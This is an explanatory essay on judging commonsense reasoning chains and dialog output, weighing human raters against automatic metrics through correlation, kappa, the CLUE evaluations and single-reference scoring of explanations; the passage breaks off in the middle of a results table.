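# Human judgement and automatic metrics in the evaluation of commonsense reasoning and dialog

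## The argument for using human raters

Researchers have two main ways to evaluate text written by programs such as chatbots, translation systems and assistants that explain their actions. They ask people, called raters, to score, label or compare the outputs, or they run an automatic metric, a program that computes a score without anyone judging the individual output. Most commonly used metrics measure how closely an output resembles a reference, which is a reply or explanation that a person wrote for the same input. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) calls that resemblance a flawed proxy for quality. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) describes human evaluation as the gold standard for almost every text generation task, mainly because a single input can have several good outputs.

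Suppose a user tells a phone assistant, "If it's going to rain, remind me to bring an umbrella, because I want to stay dry." An assistant with some common sense should be able to work out how the reminder serves the goal. One explanation is that a reminder before the user leaves the house means that the user has the umbrella, can block the rain with it, and so stays dry. Another is that without a prompt, the umbrella stays by the door and its owner comes home soaked. Both explanations are fine, and they have few words in common. A third says that the user brings the umbrella, the umbrella gets wet, and so the user stays dry. It shares many words with the first but doesn't explain how the umbrella keeps the user dry.

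Each of these is a reasoning chain, a series of statements meant to lead step by step from a starting point to a goal. A program that scores each chain by comparing it with a single reference could easily rank the third above the second.

### The argument in premises

In *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules*, Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues (2021) used only human evaluation to test CLUE, a program that builds such chains for if-then-because commands. (The umbrella command is shortened from one of theirs.) They gave two reasons. The first was that the literature had no metric for whether a chain is "correct" from a commonsense perspective. The second was that dialog systems are hard to evaluate, because metrics such as BLEU and perplexity "often fail to measure true response quality". BLEU counts the short runs of words that an output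 shares with a reference, and perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text.

Set out as an argument, with the missing step filled in, this becomes:

1. No automatic metric tests whether a chain is commonsense-correct, that is, whether an ordinary person would accept its steps as plausible, relevant and sufficient in the situation.
2. BLEU and perplexity often fail to measure the quality of a reply.
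3. People can judge both.
4. So people should do the evaluating.

The argument depends on a third premise, which they leave unstated, that human raters judge accurately. The lack of a suitable automatic metric doesn't make human judgement accurate. They come closest to stating the premise when they say that participants in their user study needed no special expertise because "most humans possess common sense regarding day-to-day activities". Most people surely do have common sense about things like umbrellas, but that doesn't show they can score somebody else's chain consistently.

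The first two premises are also weaker than they look. Premise 1 describes the literature as it stood in 2021, and one good metric would overturn it. The full sentence behind Premise 2 begins "It is debated that", which could mean that researchers dispute the point or that some of them argue for it. Either way, it is a weaker claim than "studies have shown". Premise 2 also covers only BLEU and perplexity, so even if it is true, a third metric might do better. To reach the conclusion, an evaluator therefore needs to show that people judge these outputs better than the best available metric does, by enough to justify the cost.

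### Correlation

Researchers usually test a premise like the second with what *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) calls a validation study. They score the same outputs with both the metric and human raters, then calculate how well the two sets of scores correlate.

Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line. For metric scores x and human scores y, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

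r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to ranks instead of raw scores, so only the order matters. Both correlations run from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no relation of the kind measured) to 1. Suppose raters give five chains the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a metric gives the same chains 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Spearman is 1 because the order is identical. Pearson is about 0.91 because the jump from 0.4 to 0.9 takes the scores off a straight line.

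Reiter borrows a standard from medicine to judge whether a metric correlates well enough with human judgement to replace it. Medical researchers sometimes test an AIDS drug by its effect on the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Doctors can rely on this surrogate measure only if it predicts survival. Following criteria from a German institute that assesses treatments, Reiter calls a correlation of 0.85 or more high, 0.70 to 0.85 medium, and 0 to 0.70 low. A correlation of 0.4 may be statistically significant and still be too low for the metric to replace human raters.

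### Agreement between raters

Premise 3 needs a different tool, since the people are now the ones under test. If two raters cannot agree on which chains are correct, it is hard to see what their scores measure. Simple percentage agreement is misleading here because raters agree some of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one uses each label. Here are two imaginary raters who label 50 chains.

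| | Rater 2: correct | Rater 2: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: correct | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Rater 1: incorrect | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The two raters agree on 35 + 5 = 40 chains, so pₒ = 0.80. That seems high, but each rater says "correct" 80% of the time. If they did so at random, they would both say "correct" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the chains and "incorrect" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so pₑ = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If the 40 agreements were split evenly, 20 "correct" and 20 "incorrect", with the same ten disagreements, pₒ would still be 0.80, but pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60.

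Kappa in this form handles two raters and unordered categories. For more raters, graded scales or missing ratings, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a graded scale, alpha can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

There is no settled threshold for an acceptable kappa. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as the level above which people generally consider it acceptable. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), a leading study against BLEU that Arabshahi and colleagues cite for premise 2, Liu, Lowe and colleagues had 25 volunteers rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5. They dropped two volunteers whose kappa with the others was below 0.2, and described the median of about 0.55 as moderate to strong, though it falls just short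 of 0.6. This is less of a problem than it seems, because individual differences average out when many people rate the same reply. When Liu and colleagues split their raters at random into two halves, the halves ranked the replies almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.95.

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns against treating correlation as agreement. A lenient rater who scores three chains 3, 4 and 5 correlates perfectly with a strict rater who scores them 1, 2 and 3, though the two never give the same chain the same score. This difference hardly matters for finding the best chain, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether a chain is good enough to use.

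### Reliability and validity

Agreement is evidence of reliability, which means that repeating the measurement gives much the same result. It doesn't establish validity, which is whether the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A word counter is perfectly reliable but can't measure whether a chain makes sense. Human raters can have the same problem. If they are told to accept every chain that mentions an umbrella, they will agree closely, which is why James notes that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement. Low agreement may come from a chain that really is ambiguous, such as one that makes sense only if the user walks to work.

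Researchers test validity in several ways, but this debate relies mostly on correlation with an accepted standard. *AutoMetrics* (2025) uses the usual term for this, criterion validity, and takes human labels as the standard. This creates a difficulty for the argument above, because a low correlation between BLEU and human ratings counts against BLEU only if the ratings are themselves valid. The conclusion and most of the evidence for premise 2 therefore both depend on premise 3.

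Evaluators could instead measure outcomes rather than opinions. For the umbrella command, they could check whether the reminder arrived before the user left the house. Such studies are rare. Reiter reviewed 34 papers that compare BLEU with human evaluation and found only one that compared the BLEU scores of whole systems with how well people performed a task with the systems' help. All of its correlations were low or negative. A single paper is weak evidence, but it suggests that the case against BLEU would still hold if BLEU were compared with outcomes instead of opinions.

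### Scoring one output and ranking systems

"Does the metric work?" is really two questions. At the output level, the metric has to tell a good reply from a bad one. At the system level, it has to put whole systems in the right order once somebody has averaged their scores over many inputs. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for both. For n inputs and m systems, with human scores X and metric scores Y:

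output-level correlation = (1/n) Σᵢ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

system-level correlation = C(X̄, Ȳ)

C is any correlation coefficient, Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the scores of the m systems on input i, and X̄ and Ȳ are the systems' average scores. The two results can differ as much as they do in this invented example, which adds a second command: "If it snows tonight, wake me up early, because I want to get to work on time."

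| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella command: raters | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Umbrella command: metric | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Snow command: raters | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Snow command: metric | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average: raters | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Average: metric | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The Pearson correlation is 1 on the umbrella command and −1 on the snow command, where the metric exactly reverses the order, so the output-level correlation is their average, 0. The system-level correlation, which compares the systems' averages, is still 1. Someone using this metric would therefore pick the right system, but would pick the worst chain for the snow command.

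With real data, a metric can be more reliable over a large test set than on single outputs mainly because its errors on single outputs tend to cancel. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) wrote in *BLEU* that their metric needs to match human judgement only as an average over a whole body of test sentences. In their example, a fluent translation with the phrase "East Asian economy" is heavily penalised if every reference happens to have "economy of East Asia", but every system runs the same risk. Reiter's review of 284 correlations supports this for machine translation, where correlations were mostly medium or high for systems and poor for single texts. For programs that generate other kinds of text, they were poor at both levels, so a dialog researcher cannot assume that the good result from translation applies to dialog.

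The cancelling also fails when the errors fall on systems unequally. *REBEAL* (2026) reports a test in which researchers ranked nine translation systems with several metrics, then corrupted the references in seven different ways and ranked them again. Five kinds of damage barely mattered: at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed places. When the damage consisted of swapped entities, two of the metrics reversed 8 pairs. (The comparison is with each metric's own earlier ranking, so it measures reliability and leaves validity open.)

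A metric can also correlate well with raters across individual replies but rank systems in the wrong order. For example, it might separate sensible replies from nonsense very well but score every reply from one long-winded system slightly too high. It could then rank that system above a slightly better one, yet its correlation with raters would stay high if all the replies were pooled, as some researchers do instead of calculating a correlation for each input and averaging the results.

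Liu and colleagues show how easily a metric's performance on whole systems can be confused with its performance on single replies. They tested metrics that compare the meanings of words, represented as lists of numbers, instead of the words themselves. On conversations about technical problems with the Ubuntu operating system, one such metric gave a neural network a score of 0.650 and two simpler keyword-based programs 0.571 and 0.536, with margins of error of only 0.003. But on single replies from the same source, its Spearman correlation with the raters was −0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A clear gap between systems' scores does not prove that people would rank the systems in the same order.

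Whether to evaluate whole systems or individual outputs depends on the use. Gehrmann and colleagues complain that current practice is designed to select the best model and does little to measure how good that model is. CLUE asks a user to confirm a chain before storing it as knowledge, so it needs judgements of individual outputs. A metric that correctly ranked CLUE against other systems would not provide them.

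### Why researchers keep using metrics

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for developers who change their translation systems every day and need to know the same day whether the changes helped. Human evaluation could take weeks or months, and the labour could not be reused, whereas a metric costs almost nothing to run again. They called BLEU an understudy for human judges, to be used when checks must be quick or frequent.

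Metrics are also more repeatable than panels of people. The same output, reference and settings give the same BLEU score in any laboratory. Papers often report too little about their human evaluations for anyone to repeat them. Celikyilmaz and colleagues cite a sample of papers in which only 57% reported how many people took part.

The speed and repeatability of automatic metrics explain why researchers use them, but they don't rebut the premises, because a fast, repeatable metric can still be wrong. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. They found automatic metrics in about 95% of the papers, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. The use of human evaluation across tasks roughly follows the evidence on where metrics work. Papers on translation, where BLEU has its best record,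 were about half as likely as other papers to include human evaluation, and papers on dialog were slightly more likely. But BLEU was still the most common automatic metric in dialog research.

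## What makes a reasoning chain correct by common sense

Whether premise 1 holds depends on what makes a reasoning chain correct by common sense, which Arabshahi and colleagues don't explain. They define a proof only formally, as a series of statements in which the end of each statement is close in meaning to the start of the next.

An ordinary person could object to a chain on four grounds, so a correct chain has to meet four conditions:

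1. Each step is plausible.
2. Each step follows from the one before.
3. The chain fits the situation that the user described.
4. No step that the listener needs is missing.

In *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning*, Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues (2020) introduced the if-then-because task and CORGI, the program on which they later built CLUE. In one of their commands, the user asks the assistant to wake them early if it snows so that they get to work on time. Most people would accept CORGI's reasoning chain: more than two inches of snow causes traffic, traffic lengthens the commute, a longer commute means leaving home earlier, and waking earlier makes that possible.

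The chain also includes the amount of snow, which the user never mentioned. Arabshahi and colleagues call such unstated conditions presumptions, and they depend on the user's goal. Someone who wants to get to work on time wants an early alarm only if the snow will slow traffic, and only on a working day, but someone who wants to see snow for the first time would want one even for a flurry.

A step can be plausible and still not fit the situation. In another command, a user asks for a reminder to close the windows if thunderstorms are coming, because they want to keep the house dry. The researchers queried COMET, a language model that generates everyday causes and effects, about closed windows. One version returned statements about blocking the sun and another returned statements about keeping the house warm, which are true of closed windows but irrelevant to keeping the house dry.

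The second condition requires a step to help bring about the goal, not just be related to it. When CORGI asked how it could know that the home stays dry, one user answered "if the floor is not wet". A dry floor is a sign of a dry home but doesn't keep it dry, so it can't serve as a step towards the goal. Arabshahi and colleagues count this as a misunderstanding, though the user seems to have answered exactly what CORGI asked. People who knew the program well could guess that the question called for a cause, which probably helps explain why they succeeded on 35% of tasks, compared with about 16% for novices. CLUE instead asks what "ensures" the goal.

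CLUE's main example is harder to judge. The user wants an umbrella reminder in bad weather "because I want to stay warm". CLUE offers five explanations, and the one it ranks first, "Because I need an umbrella", doesn't explain how the reminder would keep the user warm. The user picks the second, "Because I stay dry", and adds that using the umbrella keeps them dry and that being dry keeps them warm. With those steps added, the chain is fairly good, since wet clothes make people cold. But it works only if the bad weather is rain, and a dry person can still be cold in winter. Raters might therefore disagree about whether the chain is acceptable when staying dry helps someone stay warm but isn't always enough.

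The fourth condition is the vaguest, because how large a gap a chain may leave depends on the listener. In a dialog that CORGI counted as a success, a user explained that they would remain dry if they had an umbrella, and would have an umbrella if CORGI reminded them to bring it. Nobody mentioned opening the umbrella, but listeners fill in that step without noticing. Many would want an explanation, though, if they were told that an umbrella keeps someone warm. A rule about the number of steps therefore wouldn't settle how large a gap is acceptable.

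### Validity, truth, right answers and faithfulness

Commonsense correctness is different from logical validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. The ordinary inference that someone carrying an umbrella will stay dry in the rain is not valid, because the wind might turn the umbrella inside out. The argument "If I carry an umbrella, it never rains; I am carrying one; so it won't rain" is valid, but nobody with common sense would accept it.

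Everyday reasoning relies on generalisations that have exceptions, and a rater's verdict can depend on whether someone mentions the exceptions. *General aptitude and the assumption of truth in deductively rational reasoning* reports that 38 of 44 psychology students judged "If it is a bird, then it can fly" to be false after being reminded that ostriches and penguins are birds. No group answered without the reminder, so it isn't clear how much it mattered. Still, raters asked whether a chain is "true" may well apply a stricter standard than raters asked whether it makes sense.

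A reasoning chain can be wrong even when it uses a true statement, such as one that explains a dry house by saying that closed windows block the sun. People can also regard a false explanation as common sense. *Common sense*, an article on folk knowledge in biology and medicine, reports an explanation from the Ao-Naga people of north-east India that insects can see at night "because they cannot close their eyes", which isn't how insects see in the dark. What counts as common sense also changes over time. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (2024) gives the example that the Earth goes round the Sun, which is now common knowledge but once was not.

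Many true statements are not common sense, because people have to look them up. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) distinguishes commonsense knowledge from other knowledge partly by whether people can learn it from their own experience. The paper examines all 1,221 development questions of CommonsenseQA, a test of commonsense knowledge for language models, and finds that about 22% depend on other knowledge. An evaluator can check those questions in an encyclopedia, but can't look up whether a reasoning chain about an umbrella leaves out too much.

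Scoring only the final answer, as some evaluators do, can't work for CLUE because the user supplies that answer by stating in the command that the action serves the goal. Every chain therefore reaches the same conclusion, including the one from the first section in which the user stays dry because the umbrella gets wet. A good chain can also end in a wrong answer. If the forecast is for rain and the day turns out sunny, the reasoning behind taking the umbrella was still sensible.

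Lastly, a chain can be sensible without being faithful, that is, without describing the computation that produced the output. An assistant could send an umbrella reminder whenever the word "rain" appears and have a language model write a good explanation afterwards. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that a system might reach human-like judgements through entirely non-human internal representations. CLUE tends to have the opposite fault. Its chain is the path that its search found, so it is faithful to the search even when it makes no sense. In either case, a rater who sees only the text can't tell whether the chain is faithful.

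### How CLUE finds and ranks a chain

CLUE splits the command into a state, an action and a goal, then uses one of three logic templates, each with two claims to prove. For the snow command, the first claim is that snow will make the user late, and the second is that waking early will get the user to work on time. Arabshahi and colleagues call a chain for one of the claims a half-proof; a full proof needs a chain for each.

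CLUE first uses CORGI, which has 228 facts and rules written by hand. If CORGI fails, CLUE queries COMET. In each one-hop query, COMET takes a phrase and a relation and generates phrases that complete the pair. Some relations link a phrase to its effects, and others link it to its preconditions. For example, given "I drink coffee" and a relation for what must happen first, COMET can produce "pouring coffee".

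Trying every relation on every answer quickly produces too many paths, so CLUE limits the search in two ways. One-directional search works forward from the action and, at each hop, keeps only the phrases closest in meaning to the goal. Bidirectional search works forward from the action and back from the goal, and looks for a phrase where the two meet. For example, one command asks for a reminder to bring a jacket because the user wants to stay warm on the commute. COMET produces "wear jacket" from both the jacket and staying warm, so CLUE joins the two hops into a half-proof.

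Phrases rarely match word for word, so CLUE measures how close they are. GloVe, an older method, represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector) such that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. CLUE averages the vectors of the words in each phrase and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, as they do for identical phrases. CLUE discards pairs that score below 0.8, a threshold the researchers chose after trying four values on a small part of the benchmark. It ranks the rest by score and shows the user the best five.

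This ranking is an automatic metric for reasoning chains, though Arabshahi and colleagues don't present it as one. Its weakness is that it scores only how well the two phrases match where the hops meet, not whether the action leads to the first phrase or the second phrase leads to the goal. A chain therefore gets a perfect score of 1 if COMET produces the same irrelevant phrase from both ends.

The choice of vectors matters too. With vectors from BERT, a newer language model, the number of half-proofs that experts accepted fell from 67 to 52. BERT's vectors for "I sleep" and "sleep" were less similar than its vectors for pairs of unrelated single words such as "ski" and "spoil".

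### The experts' check

Arabshahi and colleagues had experts review the chains for 132 commands, but they don't describe the experts' expertise. The most successful version was a two-hop bidirectional search for the claim that the action leads to the goal. With it, experts verified a half-proof for 67 commands. CLUE ranked the verified chain first for 42 of these and ranked something else above it for the other 25. Two-hop search in one direction did worse, with verified chains for 21 commands, 10 of them top-ranked.

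The ranking put the right chain first in about 63% of the cases that had one. That may be good enough to draw up a shortlist of five for a person to choose from, but it isn't enough to replace the person. The figure also doesn't cover the other 65 commands. If CLUE gave high scores to bad chains for many of them, the ranking is worse than 63% suggests, but the researchers don't count false positives for half-proofs.

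Experts verified CLUE's full proofs for 17 of the 132 commands, or about 13%. Relying on the top-ranked chain alone gave 13 successes and 3 false positives. If those two counts don't overlap, nearly one in five of the proofs that CLUE would have accepted without human help was wrong. Nine of the 17 verified proofs came from a template with only 17 commands, so CLUE proved about half of the commands in that template and 8 of the other 115.

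The human standard has its own problems. An appendix lists 32 of the verified half-proofs, and some are hard to defend.

| Action | Goal | Phrases where the hops meet | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind me to bring a jacket | Stay warm on my commute | wear jacket / wear jacket | 1.00 |
| Remind me to take my office keys | Be able to unlock my office door | go to work / go to work | 1.00 |
| Give me a less congested path | Minimise my driving time | i drive fast / i drive fast | 1.00 |
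| Remind me to relax for an hour | Achieve work-life balance | make me feel good / make me look good | 0.97 |
| Tell me about an author's reading | See the author | go to bookstore / go to store | 0.89 |

The jacket chain is fine, but the office keys chain isn't, because CLUE labels both hops "causes desire". Read literally, these labels mean that taking the keys makes the user want to go to work, and so does being able to unlock the door. That gives two causes of the same wish and leaves out the obvious step between them, that keys open locks. Driving fast does shorten a trip, but an empty road saves time even for someone who drives slowly. Looking good has little to do with work-life balance.

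Experts accepted all five. Perhaps they were judging whether CLUE had found something useful along the way, which is a more lenient question than whether the chain explains how the action achieves the goal. Arabshahi and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with each other, so a second panel might have verified 40 half-proofs instead of 67. The comparison of 42 with 67 therefore shows that CLUE's ranking and the experts often disagreed, but it is weaker evidence about which was right. In the clearest cases, the experts could at least point to a better chain.

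### The user study

In the second experiment, 29 students and recent graduates in computing and engineering talked to CLUE. Each worked through nine or ten commands, for a total of 288 attempts. CORGI proved 65 of them, or 22.6%. CLUE then proved 23 that CORGI had failed on, bringing the total to 88, or 30.6%.

The abstract reports a 35% higher success rate. This gain is relative, since 23 is 35% of 65. The absolute gain, which the researchers also report in the body of the paper, is 8 percentage points, or 23 of 288 attempts. CLUE proved about one in ten of the 223 attempts that CORGI left unproved.

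Even the 8 points may not all be due to COMET. CLUE takes over only when CORGI has failed, so its users got another round of questions. Some of the 23 might have succeeded if CORGI had asked again. The study didn't include a version that asked the extra questions without offering COMET's five options, so it can't separate the two effects.

It is also unclear what a success means. The user chooses one of CLUE's five explanations, or rejects them all, and then explains the connection in their own words. CLUE adds the explanation to its knowledge and tries to complete the proof. In the umbrella example, the user supplied both of the steps that link the umbrella to staying warm. Users contributed 70 new pieces of knowledge this way. They also approved about 65% of the chains that CLUE extracted, but it would be odd for users to reject chains they had helped to build.

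The results by template suggest that CLUE's successes owed much to its users. For one template, the experts had verified a full proof for only 1 command in 50, yet that template accounted for 17 of CLUE's 23 successes with users.

The study therefore measures whether a person and CLUE can build a chain together, which is a fair test of a program meant to learn from conversation. It doesn't rate the chains independently, which would require other people to judge the finished chains without knowing who contributed what.

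Failures are just as hard to interpret. In the CORGI study, a user who wanted a warning before the water went off explained that a reminder would let them fill bottles. Arabshahi and colleagues call this a successful transfer of knowledge, but CORGI could not complete the proof because it required the same answer in two parts. The attempt therefore lowers the success rate, even though the chain was correct by any ordinary standard.

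### How far people share common sense

All of these judgements assume that people largely agree about what makes sense. The usual definition of common sense is "what all sensible people know". CSSLab explains in *How “Common” is Common Sense?* that this definition is circular, because we judge whether people are sensible by whether they have common sense.

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, of the same lab at the University of Pennsylvania, avoided this circularity by surveying people. For *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), they collected 4,407 claims from sources such as news articles, campaign emails, books of aphorisms and AI knowledge bases. According to CSSLab, 2,046 people each read 50 randomly chosen claims and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

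Whiting and Watts used the answers to calculate two numbers for each claim. Consensus is c = 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of people who agree with the claim. It is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. Awareness, a, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority view. The claim's "commonsensicality" is the geometric mean of the two, m = √(c × a), so a claim needs high consensus and high awareness to score well.

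Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) work through the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country" in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. Of 22 raters, 19 agreed with the claim (p = 0.86), which gives a consensus score of c = 0.73, and 21 thought that most people would agree (a = 0.95). Together, c and a give m = 0.83. "Eighty percent of success is showing up" had much lower consensus, as only 12 of 21 raters agreed with it.

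Nguyen and colleagues found that facts scored about 9 points higher than opinions on average, and that claims about the physical world scored higher than claims about social life. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that age, education and political leaning had no significant influence on a person's score, but that the ability to read other people did. The raters were all US residents recruited online, so this finding doesn't extend to differences between countries.

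Nguyen and colleagues also split the raters into random halves and calculated every claim's score in each half. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.60. It was 0.95 between halves of the panel that rated chatbot replies for Liu, Lowe and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.60 measures how consistently two groups identify which claims are widely shared, not how often they disagree about whether a claim is true. Part of the shortfall is also chance, because each claim had an average of 23 raters, so each half had only about a dozen.

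Agreement shrinks quickly when people have to share several beliefs at once. Whiting and Watts estimated what share of people hold the same views on a given share of the claims. In seminar slides on their paper, titled *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Liu (2024) reads from their graph that about 8% of people share a quarter of the claims and almost nobody shares half. These figures come from 50 selected claims, and a statistical model filled in most of the answers because no one had rated every claim. Liu notes that the true overlap is probably smaller. The test is strict, though, because people count as sharing a claim only if they give the same answer to both questions about it.

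A reasoning chain poses a milder version of the same problem. If 90% of people accept each step of a four-step chain, and acceptance of each step is independent of the others, only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, would accept the whole chain. People who accept one step probably tend to accept the others, so the real figure would be higher. But raters can still agree closely about single facts and disagree about chains. Whiting and Watts tested only single claims, so their results can't show how much people disagree about chains.

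Relying on a single expert, such as the person who writes a test, is even riskier. Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer questions from nine tests of everyday and social reasoning, each with one official answer per question. On average, people's answers matched the official one 69.7% of the time. On Social IQA, which covers typical social situations, they matched 68% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The researchers deliberately chose subjective topics such as morality and humour, so the result is little evidence about less subjective questions like the umbrella example.

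A mismatch between the official answer and participants' ratings doesn't always mean that people disagree with each other. One question asked whether "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is a supportive remark. The official answer was no, but participants gave the remark an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. Most of them leaned towards calling it supportive, so asking a group would have caught the error in the official answer.

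The people who judge whether a reasoning chain makes sense have to be the right group. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of physical common sense in more than 100 languages and cultures, cites evidence that tests adapted to a particular place track human judgements of a model's quality better than translated tests do. The two inches of snow in CORGI's example will stop traffic in some cities and go unnoticed in others. The students who tried CLUE could judge what made sense to students like themselves, but someone would have to check whether their judgements hold for other users.

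Some disagreement remains even within one group, because both sides have a reasonable case. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) gives the example of whether someone who ate a burrito ate a sandwich. Better instructions could settle that by defining a sandwich, and could settle the umbrella case by stating whether the action must guarantee the goal or only help. But then raters would be applying the researchers' rule, so their agreement would no longer be evidence that common sense is shared.

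*On Reality and the Limits of Language Data* (2022) asked people about relationships between everyday concepts and kept as common sense only the questions on which at least 80% gave the same answer. This works for a test, because its designers can drop the other questions, but a phone assistant can't ignore a command just because people would disagree about it.

Arabshahi and colleagues take a more personal view of correctness, accepting that users with different habits may need different proofs for the same command. They call the proofs "tailored to users". This is sensible for an assistant that serves one person, since a panel's opinion hardly matters if the user finds the chain convincing. But it makes systems harder to compare, because a chain that satisfied the person who helped to write it might not satisfy anyone else.

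## Scoring explanations against a single reference

To score explanations without raters, researchers usually compare each one with a single reference, which they call the gold explanation. For free text, they can use BLEU or a similar metric. If systems pick their explanations from a fixed stock of facts, a program can simply count matches. Precision (P) is the share of the system's facts that are also in the gold explanation, recall (R) is the share of the gold facts that the system included, and F1 combines the two:

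F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from HotpotQA, a test in which a system answers a question and marks the Wikipedia sentences that support its answer. The question asks for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. The gold explanation has two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one giving the Kalahari's area. A real system answered correctly, but it marked the sentence placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. They would be the same if it had marked the sentence giving the Kalahari's area instead of the one placing Ghanzi there, so the scores don't show that the explanation left out the answer.

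Scoring an explanation against a single reference assumes that a good explanation resembles the one somebody wrote. Schuff and colleagues describe the assumption in terms of users, for whom explanations with higher scores are supposed to be more helpful. They had crowdworkers rate the output of ten real HotpotQA systems and found that the scores correlated poorly with the ratings. They also found that the scores became less informative the more developers used them, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people aim for it.

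When explanations are scored against a single reference, a good explanation can score badly because it differs from the reference, and a bad one can score well because it shares the reference's words.

### Good explanations that score zero

Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied the first kind of failure in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*. They had built models that seemed well reasoned but scored poorly against simple baselines. They used WorldTree V2, a set of about 4,400 school science questions, each with one gold explanation assembled from a stock of about 9,000 facts. The explanations average six facts and have at most 16.

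One question asks what will most likely happen when people clear trees from the land, and the answer is soil erosion. The gold explanation has four facts: a tree is a plant, plants have roots, roots inhibit soil erosion, and removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. One model produced five different facts: soil erosion is the movement of soil by wind or water, tree roots reduce it, clearing a forest means cutting down trees, a deforested area is one where people have cut down trees, and more deforestation means more erosion.

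Both chains give the same reason, but they share no facts, so precision is 0 out of 5 and recall is 0 out of 4. Five irrelevant facts would get the same scores. The model's single fact about tree roots covers the content of the first three gold facts. The model's chain is arguably easier to follow, because it connects clearing land with cutting down trees, while the gold explanation leaves readers to infer that connection.

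Jansen and colleagues wanted to find out how many useful facts the gold explanations leave out. Checking every fact against every question would have taken about 40 million ratings, so they used BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, to shortlist about 29 facts per question. Three graduate research assistants in education, each with 8 to 20 years of science teaching experience, spent several months rating the 126,000 shortlisted facts. Two of them independently rated each fact as 0 (irrelevant), 1 (extra detail), 2 (important) or 3 (core).

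The teachers accepted 98.5% of the gold facts as relevant. They also found about 80,600 relevant facts that were not in the gold explanations, or roughly 18 per question. Of these, 37,000 were extra detail that an explanation can omit without leaving a gap. But the gold explanations contained only 54% of the facts that the teachers rated as core.

The teachers found the task hard. They gave the same rating 61% of the time, for a kappa of 0.46, though 88% of their disagreements were by a single point. They differed mostly over how much detail an explanation needs. Jansen and colleagues averaged the two ratings and rounded up, so a fact that one teacher called irrelevant and the other called extra detail counts as relevant. The count of 80,600 relevant facts is therefore probably somewhat too high. The count of 43,600 important or core facts is more reliable, because a fact could reach that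 level only if both teachers saw some relevance in it or one of them rated it core.

### How undercounting changes a ranking

Low scores would do little harm if every model's score fell by the same amount, since the best model would still come first. Jansen and colleagues checked whether this was so by having three models rank the stock of facts by relevance to each question. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 when all the relevant facts are at the top.

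| Model | Only gold facts count | Important and core facts count | Extra detail counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

TFR-BERT, a version of BERT trained for ranking, comes last of the three models when scored against the gold explanations, but first when scored against the facts the teachers thought important. This reversal may partly reflect training, since TFR-BERT learned from the teachers' ratings and the other two models learned from the gold explanations. It also disappears when extra detail counts, with TFR-BERT again in last place.

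A second comparison is more convincing. Three models each wrote explanations for 50 questions, using about eight facts per explanation. One of the researchers judged an explanation complete if it led from question to answer without significant gaps. The automatic score counted it as complete only if it contained every gold fact that the teachers had rated important or core. Both methods also measured relevance, as the share of an explanation's facts that bear on the question.

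| Model | Relevance: automatic | Relevance: expert | Complete: automatic | Complete: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
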